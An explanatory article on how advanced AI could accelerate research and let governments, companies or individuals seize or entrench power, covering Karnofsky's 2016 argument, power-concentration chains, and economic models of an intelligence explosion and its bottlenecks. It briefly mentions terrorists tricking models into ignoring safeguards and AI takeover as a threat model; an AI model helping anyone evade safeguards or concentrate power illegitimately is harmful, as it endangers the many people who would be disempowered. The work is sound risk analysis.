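# AI as an accelerator of powerful technologies, and its misuse to seize or entrench power

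## The argument and where it came from

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take over much of the work of scientists and engineers, and so accelerate the development of other technologies, from medicines and energy sources to weapons and surveillance tools. Writers on AI governance, the study of how societies should manage AI, warn that the people who control such an accelerator would get first use of whatever it helps to invent. With a large enough advantage, a government, a company or even one person might dominate everyone else, and might keep doing so indefinitely.

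The harm described in this warning could happen even if the AI did exactly what its operators asked, because they could ask for something harmful. The danger is also hard to separate from the benefits, since a system that speeds up the search for a vaccine could also speed up the search for a pathogen.

### Karnofsky's statement of 2016

Holden Karnofsky made the argument in a single paragraph of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016. He led the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was explaining why it would devote more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other cause. He wrote that one of the main ways AI could transform the world is by enabling or accelerating the development of one or more enormously powerful technologies. These could become tools of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals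 or institutions". He thought the potential damage was "nearly limitless" and possibly permanent, on the condition that AI caused enough acceleration of a powerful enough technology.

Karnofsky did not want misuse to dominate people's thinking about AI, any more than it should for other powerful technologies. He expected AI progress to be good on the whole, for reasons that included faster medical science and cleaner energy. He asked whether anyone could lay the groundwork in 2016 for avoiding misuse later, and tentatively concluded that they could, despite long-standing doubts about how much such early work could achieve.

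In 2015, Coefficient Giving's staff had written an earlier overview with the same title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It warned that governments or other organisations might use advanced AI as a weapon or an instrument of social control. Its examples were AI that sifts surveillance data and AI that manages a country's military strategy. The second could destabilise nuclear deterrence as soon as a rival anticipated it. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu and an adviser to the funder, suggested that such uses might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI. The overview mentioned research and development only in a list of skills that an AI might acquire, whereas Karnofsky made it central to his argument a year later.

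### Transformative AI, misuse and accidents

Karnofsky's condition about "enough acceleration" depends on how large a change he had in mind, and he had a term for it. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a change comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that wording leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of these ways:

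- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It can perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, for about what human workers would cost.
- It can itself be the technology that drives the change, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

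The accelerator argument rests on AI speeding up research, which Karnofsky explicitly distinguished from surveillance and weapons that run on AI. The two can overlap in practice, because AI might help design drones that other AI then flies. But the distinction affects what to watch for, because an AI that speeds up research could be worse than people at most other things and still count as transformative. Terms such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, would exclude such a system. Karnofsky's list of technologies that might remake the world included the power to modify human bodies and brains, very cheap clean energy, manufacturing with atomic precision, and a social science good enough to redesign how people think and live. He believed unexpectedly strong progress in AI could bring several of them forward at once.

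Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI, or what it helps to invent, to do great harm or take power. Accident risk is the risk that AI pursues goals nobody intended, for instance because its programmers failed to specify what they meant. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove most of the accident risk but none of the misuse risk. It might even increase misuse risk, because an aspiring dictator would want an obedient AI.

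The people who made this argument meant more than crime by "misuse." Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as the funder's program officer for the subject, imagined a government or company gaining a very strong advantage in AI and using it against the interests of most people. He classed that as misuse, whether or not it breaks any law.

Even this broad sense of misuse can leave out earlier causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people who sort risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a chain of causes. They gave the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although nobody misused the trains and they worked as designed. Similarly, a government that rushes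 its weapons research because it fears a rival may end up with the means to rule others without having wanted to, and keeping AI away from bad people would not prevent this.

### Destroying and ruling

Karnofsky's sentence groups authoritarians with terrorists, but they want different things from AI. Amodei, who by then was running Anthropic, a leading AI company, distinguished the two dangers in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He treated "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" as separate threats with different culprits.

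Small groups can cause destruction too. Amodei argues that the world has been protected so far because the people able to cause mass death rarely want to. A trained virologist usually has a career and much else to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and some of the means, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people, but it lacked the ability to use contagious agents. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner the virologist's skill. The best objection he raises to his own argument is that few such people would have the patience for months of guided laboratory work, but he calls this flimsy protection because an attack has to succeed only once.

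Ruling is harder, because a ruler has to overcome organised opposition and keep it down. That takes money, computing power, some kind of police or army, and usually a claim to be obeyed, so misuse to rule favours people who already hold power. Amodei worries about it more than about destruction. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the possible offenders, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic states with large data centres, and then AI companies, by implication including his own. His company supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and he campaigns against selling chips to China, so his ranking deserves some caution. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also finds that the already powerful have an advantage, even with new weapons of mass destruction. It judges that large companies and governments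 are the most likely to control AI capable of inventing such weapons. Terrorists would have to steal a model, trick it into ignoring its safeguards, or use one that its developer had released for anyone to run.

These two dangers call for opposite precautions. Spreading powerful AI widely gives access to more people who want to cause destruction, while confining it to a few increases the advantage of any of them who want to rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not assume that either approach is safe.

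### Five links

The argument about ruling has five links:

1. AI speeds up research.
2. The research yields powerful technologies.
3. Access to the AI, or to what it invents, is unequal.
4. Unequal access becomes control over people.
5. That control lasts.

Karnofsky stated the first two outright and touched on the last when he wrote of permanent effects. He covered the middle of the chain only with the phrase "in the wrong hands". Others have since worked on both ends of the chain. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They list takeover by the humans who control such AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

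The last three links concern power concentration, in which one person, group, company or country can impose its will with few effective checks. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define an extreme form with three conditions. AI must enable a few actors to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The world today is far from meeting this demanding standard. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. But the concern has spread well beyond one funder's blog. *PowerBench* (2026), which measures how readily language models help users who seek to shift power, notes that a United Nations advisory body listed power concentration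 among the risks of AI in 2024, and that Anthropic's policies prohibit assisting it when it is illegitimate.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. AI might stop improving, or slow laboratory experiments might hold research back no matter how much thinking AI can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect much less acceleration in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics and computer science. This unevenness also matters for the second link, because advances in mathematics would not by themselves give anyone military power.

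Access might also stay fairly equal. If AI that improves AI brings only a brief burst of progress, developers who are behind can catch up, and 80,000 Hours adds that commercial competition could keep strong models widely available. For now, though, a few companies dominate AI hardware. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia took 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these firms make their money by selling or renting much of that hardware to others, so concentrated ownership is weaker evidence of unequal use than it seems.

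The step from access to control seems the least obvious of the five. People who hold power now will fight to keep it, as 80,000 Hours says, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Capturing one government would not mean controlling the world either, because no single institution makes all the important decisions. Rapid technological change might weaken these defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years of technology squeezed into ten, while courts, elections and human deliberation would not run ten times faster. On that timescale, the first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours.

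Finally, control tends not to last, because rulers die, their generals and officials turn on them, and rival states grow stronger. Stead and Hobbs think AI could remove several of these limits, for example by replacing the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation a ruler now needs. But each case needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise holds that concentration of power does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment without an explanation of how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

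The conclusion needs all five links, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each link has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that they all hold is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. At 90 percent per link it is 59 percent, and at 50 percent it is 3 percent. These inputs are invented, and the arithmetic can overstate the doubt if the chances given to later links ignore the earlier ones. An enormous technological advantage would make control more likely and also help it last, so someone who doubts both steps today should doubt them less if the first three links have held. Tyranny could also arise without all five links. A regime could entrench itself with AI surveillance, for example, even if AI did not accelerate research.

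A low total probability would not settle the matter, because Karnofsky was weighing probabilities against stakes and was openly interested in unlikely scenarios with very large effects. A dictatorship that falls after thirty years also fails only the fifth link in the chain, and it still does damage before it falls.

In 2016, even the first link was a forecast. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and he thought the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day. His organisation later called that estimate very contentious in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* (Coefficient Giving). Half of those 20 years have now passed. Amodei reports that AI writes much of the code at Anthropic and is already substantially speeding up work on the next generation of models, so people can begin to check the first link against evidence.

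## How more AI research labour could speed up technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century's technological progress in a decade, based on economists' standard equation for how the amount of research affects the pace of technology. They call such a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress a technology explosion. The cause would be a rise in research effort, meaning all the thinking work that people and AI devote to research, counted in human-researcher equivalents.

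### The idea production function

Economists call the equation an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant that adjusts for the units. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) reflect two reasons why extra researchers achieve less than one might expect.

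Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and the parameter λ accounts for this. If λ were 1, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast.

Ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, probably because people find the easy ones first, and β measures how steeply the difficulty rises. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated that the effective number of researchers had risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while technology went on improving at roughly the same rate. With λ at 0.75, their data imply a β of 2.4, which means that each time the level of technology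 doubles, keeping the same rate of improvement takes about nine times the research effort.

In the long run the two effects balance, and technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, so with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology grows by 1.25 percent a year. Over a hundred years, that makes technology about 3.5 times better, which is what "a century's worth" of progress means in this model.

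### A century in a decade

Technology would have to grow by 12.5 percent a year to advance ten times as fast. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, research effort would first have to jump by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5-fold, rather than tenfold. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent, because the easy ideas would run out ten times as fast. That growth multiplies effort by another 29 over the decade (1.4^10), for a total increase of about 620-fold. (A footnote in the paper misprints the growth term, but 1.4^10 yields its total.) If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to roughly double every year and ends the decade about a thousand times higher.

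People could not supply this. The world has around ten million researchers, so a 620-fold increase would take more than six billion.

Nobody knows λ precisely, but the same argument can still reach the target across the plausible range. If λ is 0.5, the initial jump would have to be a hundredfold and the total increase about 2,900-fold. If λ is 1, the total would be 290-fold. There is some reason to think λ would be towards the upper end for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to researchers' average ability falling as the profession expands. The average ability of copies of one AI model would not fall as their number grew.

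### Where the research effort would come from

The supply of AI labour grows as models become more efficient, so each chip can run more of them, and as chips become more numerous and powerful. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated the first effect at about tenfold a year and the second at about 2.5-fold. These rates multiply, so the number of AI workers of a given ability could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, an initial 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would outnumber the world's human researchers in under eighteen months. AI's contribution to research could therefore look negligible for years and then quickly make up most of the total.

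Their most direct evidence for the tenfold figure is the fall in prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (fragments of words) with GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. They also argue from the growth in training. Each year, developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power, and better algorithms were cutting the amount needed for a given result to a third, so effective training was growing more than tenfold. This argument is weaker because, by the calculation in one of their footnotes, halving the cost of running a model takes about four times as much effective training. At that rate, tenfold growth in training would cut running costs only to about a third each year, and the AI workforce would grow about eightfold instead of 25-fold.

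Later estimates suggest that the overall figure is reasonable, though its margins of error are very wide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than the sixfold growth of 2023 but matches the 2025 assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's total stock of AI computing power is growing faster, by 3.3-fold a year. The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge like that of 2023, but its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at their present rate.

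Efficiency is much harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guessed that better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse used threefold. Ho's 80 percent interval ran from twofold to fiftyfold, and he warned that his guess might change from day to day. The price of running models at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to a finding cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Part of that fall comes from better hardware.

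Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, also estimated how large an AI workforce one company could already run. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a human researcher a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, twice the number of people in the profession, though Chan and colleagues say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that AI able to match expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its capacity for research.

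MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two scenarios for how such growth would affect technology in the decade after parity, the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
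| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

Even in the conservative case, research effort grows about 16,000-fold, more than the 620-fold increase needed to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Diminishing returns offset most of the excess. MacAskill and Moorhouse solve the equation numerically and find that technology would be about 50 times better after ten years, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

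A rough hand calculation gives a lower figure. Under the equation, A^2.4 rises each year by 3 percent of its starting value times E^0.75, where E is research effort relative to its starting level. If effort grows fivefold a year, A^2.4 reaches about 4,300 times its starting value after ten years, which means A has grown about 33-fold. That is about 280 years' worth of progress, still far more than a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold. The increase in the conservative case is a thousand times that.

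### AI that improves AI

The aggressive case, unlike the conservative one, depends on AI speeding up its own development through what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a software feedback loop. AI systems find better algorithms and training data, which make the next systems more capable or more efficient. The developer then has a more skilled or larger AI workforce on the same chips, which improves the software again. Each round could be quick because no one has to build a factory.

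Most technologies that help with their own improvement do not lead to runaway progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox designing the next photocopier. It made them slightly more productive once, and the effect died out. AI could follow the same course if the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of their successors, but those successors managed only a 1.5-fold improvement, with each later gain smaller still.

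Whether software progress accelerates depends on how much software improves when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and better software allows proportionally more AI researchers to run. If doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles software performance, each doubling of performance arrives sooner than the last. If it exactly doubles performance, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it does less, progress slows. Economists measure this effect by the return to research effort, r, where doubling effort multiplies performance by 2^r. Progress therefore accelerates when r is greater than 1.

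The same condition follows from the idea production function. Let A now stand for the quality of AI software, and let research effort be proportional to A, because better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, and r is λ/β. For technology as a whole, with the numbers above, r is 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3. So the loop can accelerate only if good ideas run out much more slowly in software than elsewhere.

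### How large is the return?

Software may be such a field, but estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Early evidence came from studies such as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which examined areas including computer chess. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse concluded from this literature that an accelerating loop was about as likely as not.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates lay between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the 90 percent interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1. The other two intervals ran from 0.73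 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to calculate how quickly AI would improve once it does all of AI research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. They present this as what would happen if r stays high and nothing else slows progress. The λ of 1.40 also looks odd, because it would mean that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they duplicate one another's work, the reverse of what MacAskill and Moorhouse assume for the economy. This may mean that counts of papers do not measure research effort very well.

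When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power instead, they found that research inputs had grown about as fast as software efficiency, which implies an r of about 1. A more serious problem they noticed is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as thinking, and about two-thirds of the money goes on computing power. If AI multiplies only the thinking, their simplest correction cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, which is below the threshold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore argue that an explosion requires both that thinking can substitute for computing power and that software improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. They could not tell from their data whether the first condition holds.

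Newer evidence on the speed of software progress is mixed. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, past research was more productive than the older estimates assumed, so r should be higher. But Ho now thinks that much of the measured progress did not come from new ideas. In one study, most of a 20,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2010s language models and modern ones came from just two innovations, whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. An AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat those gains. The study is also weak evidence, because it extrapolated from small experiments to models trained with about 100,000 times more computing power. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, but still possible. Better training data might also sustain progress without larger training runs, though he did not claim to know how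 far.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. Their answer depends on the product of three quantities: the return to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. If the return to research is 1, they find that each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points, which works out at 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, because it relies on the engineers' own impressions. So the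 loop was not yet sustaining itself, but they believe it is getting stronger.

This result does not contradict Chan and colleagues, whose calculation concerns a later stage at which AI does all the work. It is also sensitive to its assumptions. The return of 1 is based on threefold software progress a year. With Ho's tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent that the engineers' reports imply. But AI companies have recently been putting far more computing power into AI-written code, which counts as research effort and would bring the estimated return back down. It seems that nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, can yet tell whether the loop has crossed the threshold.

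In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated AI progress after AI research is fully automated, with a fixed stock of chips. In their summary of the paper, they give about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They rule out a thirtyfold speed-up over a year unless someone finds a fundamentally new approach to AI.

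When r is above 1, the usual equations even predict infinite progress by some finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces that prediction to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice AI improves in rounds, because a developer has to design, train and test a system before it can help develop the next one. If each round takes at least a month, say, there can be at most twelve in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinite progress. Progress could still accelerate faster than any exponential, but the length of a round then matters as much as r, and most earlier models leave it out.

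### What the forecast assumes

Even a strong feedback loop might speed up only part of technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising an algorithm whose performance a computer can measure, from broad ones that matter across the economy. AI could become far better at narrow tasks without improving much at broad ones, in which case a huge gain in its efficiency would bring much less than a century of general progress. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, although an AI that is very good at improving algorithms might discover one that learns well in every domain.

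The century-in-a-decade calculation also depends on an equation that economists fitted to slow change. Their data cover a twentyfold rise in researchers over several generations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the result to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years. They also report an alternative suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers take on the most easily shared work first, so each doubling of their number adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then makes technology grow at about 20 percent a year, or 13 times the 1.5 percent they take as normal. That is only slightly more than the tenfold speed-up needed, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case is no longer clear once this is included. Both equations fit the past about equally well, because the past contains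 nothing like the increase in question, so the enormous margin in their main calculation gives little reason for confidence.

Counting AI in human equivalents also means assuming that enough copies of an ordinary researcher add up to a great one. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that smarter AI would add far more than extra copies do, which would make their estimates too low. The game also suggests that millions of mediocre AI researchers might add less than their number implies.

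The forecast depends above all on AI replacing human researchers, not merely helping them. Suppose a tenth of research work still requires a person, and AI does the rest instantly and for free. If every human researcher moved to that remaining tenth, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many AIs there were. If a fifth still required people, the limit would be five times as fast. By this simple estimate, making a century of progress in a decade requires AI to take over at least nine-tenths of the work, including whatever people find hardest to hand over, such as choosing which problems are worth solving. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers within years. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from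 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

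## What could slow the acceleration

Even if AI did all the thinking in research, somebody would still have to run the experiments. Biologists wait for cells to grow, drug companies wait years for the results of patient trials, and particle physicists cannot test much without an accelerator. These bottlenecks limit progress however much thinking is available. If they are severe enough, millions of AI researchers might add little to what human researchers already achieve.

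### Thinking without more experiments

Economists often represent the problem with a constant-elasticity function, which combines two inputs and uses one parameter for how well either can replace the other:

Y = [0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is thinking labour, K is physical inputs such as laboratories and materials, and Y is the research effort they produce together. Y replaces S in the idea production function. If ρ (rho) is 1, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of physical inputs. Lower values make substitution harder, and if ρ is negative, extra thinking can raise research effort only up to a limit.

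Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and L then grows without limit while K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 2 if ρ is −1 and 16 if ρ is −0.25. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the speed of progress rises only with Y^0.75. Unlimited thinking would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast if ρ is −1, and 8 times as fast if ρ is −0.25. Both are below the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

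The ceiling on Y rises in proportion to physical inputs such as equipment (K). A tenfold speed-up requires Y to reach 21.5. Even with unlimited thinking, K would have to grow almost elevenfold if ρ is −1, but only by about a third if ρ is −0.25. Sustaining that pace for ten years would require Y to reach about 620, because ideas get harder to find. K would then have to grow by about 77 percent a year if ρ is −1, or 44 percent a year if ρ is −0.25.

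In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a less restrictive formula, in which research effort is thinking to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3. They take the 0.7 from labour's share of American research spending. This formula puts no ceiling on research effort. With physical inputs fixed, a 620-fold rise in research effort takes just under 10,000 times as much thinking, which is about what they already allow for. But if ρ is in fact negative, no amount of thinking would be enough.

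It is hard to tell from historical data which formula is right, because every value of ρ gives the same Y when thinking and equipment grow in step. The formulas give different results only when one input grows far more than the other, as thinking would with AI.

The closest thing to a direct estimate concerns AI research itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu were uncertain because their two models gave opposite answers. The baseline model implies that thinking can readily replace computing power. The other model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading developers need, implies that it can replace almost none, in which case extra thinking without extra chips would achieve very little. More than a year later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still left this bottleneck to future research.

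### Weak links

Economists call a task that holds back everything else a weak link. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that such tasks could restrain growth even as automation spread, though growth might still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that shifts its budget to wherever it is most productive. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If ρ is −1, making everything in that third infinitely productive would raise the rate of progress only 2.25-fold. Much of that third pays for buildings, microscopes and other things that AI cannot replace, so Jones also considers AI that makes only half of it infinitely productive, which limits the increase to 1.44-fold. Even that would raise productivity growth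 from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, enough to make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years.

The ceiling rises steeply if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Jones calculates some of the figures below, and the rest follow from his formula.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Ceiling if all equipment becomes infinitely productive | Ceiling if half of equipment spending sees no improvement |
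|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25x | 1.44x |
| 25% | 4x | 2.25x |
| 50% | 9x | 4x |
| 75% | 36x | 9x |
| 90% | 225x | 18x |

For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks if all the equipment improves, and nearly four-fifths if only half of it does. The threshold rises to nine-tenths if more work on one task cannot make up for less on another. The share of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them.

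The evidence for a ρ of −1 is indirect. It comes from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which found negative values in every field, with a median of about −1. But the study measured how people on a team combine, which may differ from how thinking combines with equipment. Jones also points out that his computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much. AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning AI system that predicts protein structures, has not greatly accelerated drug design by itself. However, these tools are narrow, and an AI that could do most research tasks could move on to the next bottleneck.

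Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, with even less room for substitution. They calculate that infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share spent on thinking work, would raise output by less than a fifth if everyone else's work stayed the same. If the freed workers moved into the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 80 percent.

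Their simulations also let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its previous trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite income means only that the model has broken down, but the acceleration is still much slower than a century of progress in a decade.

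Jones and Tonetti based these results on an unusual source, ChatGPT's estimates of what share of tasks each industry had automated in different years. When they halved the estimated rate of automation, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than workers fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor disputes the forecast itself in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than the economists assume. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

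### Getting more from each experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for physical inputs will slow research, but they doubt it will do so enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that if experiments are scarce, it will be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing and analysing them. AI systems could also extract more from existing data and replace some physical tests with simulations, such as of how a drug moves through the body. Human workers could run additional experiments under AI direction until robots took over that work.

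Only some of these replies escape the ceiling. Choosing experiments well is already part of thinking labour, so that reply amounts to claiming that ρ is closer to zero than the economists believe. Simulation goes further because it turns a physical task into a thinking task, but scientists have to know enough about a system to simulate it, and they often run experiments because they don't. Extra workers and robots raise K directly. They can run a hundred trials at once, but they can't make a five-year trial finish in one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such fixed delays could postpone the acceleration by a few years, but think they would not prevent it.

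They also point out that technology as a whole could advance by a century even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. Benjamin Jones disagrees, because the economy needs many kinds of product at once and slow fields limit overall progress. But overall progress matters less for the danger of domination, because a government that acquires one decisive weapon gains little more if medicine has advanced as quickly.

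Amodei took a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much additional intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He accepted that experiments on cells, animals and people take time, but he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasoned that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of this progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries far more often.

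Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speed-up in biology is bold by the economists' standards. He imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but Benjamin Jones calculates that, with a ρ of −1, no number of geniuses could achieve that speed-up if more than half of human research tasks had to happen away from a computer. The forecast therefore depends on AI directing laboratory robots and human technicians as well as thinking, and on discoveries having been rare more for lack of talent than for lack of equipment.

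### Slow adoption

An invention changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They expect AI's effects, even if transformative, to unfold slowly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and widespread use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models, code editors that use them, individuals making simple apps, and finally software that people tailor closely to themselves. He warns that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

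Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to develop this view. They renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025 and plan to publish a book on the subject in 2027. In February 2026 they presented a paper on the gap between what AI agents can do and how reliably they do it, and their newsletter published an article arguing that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper.

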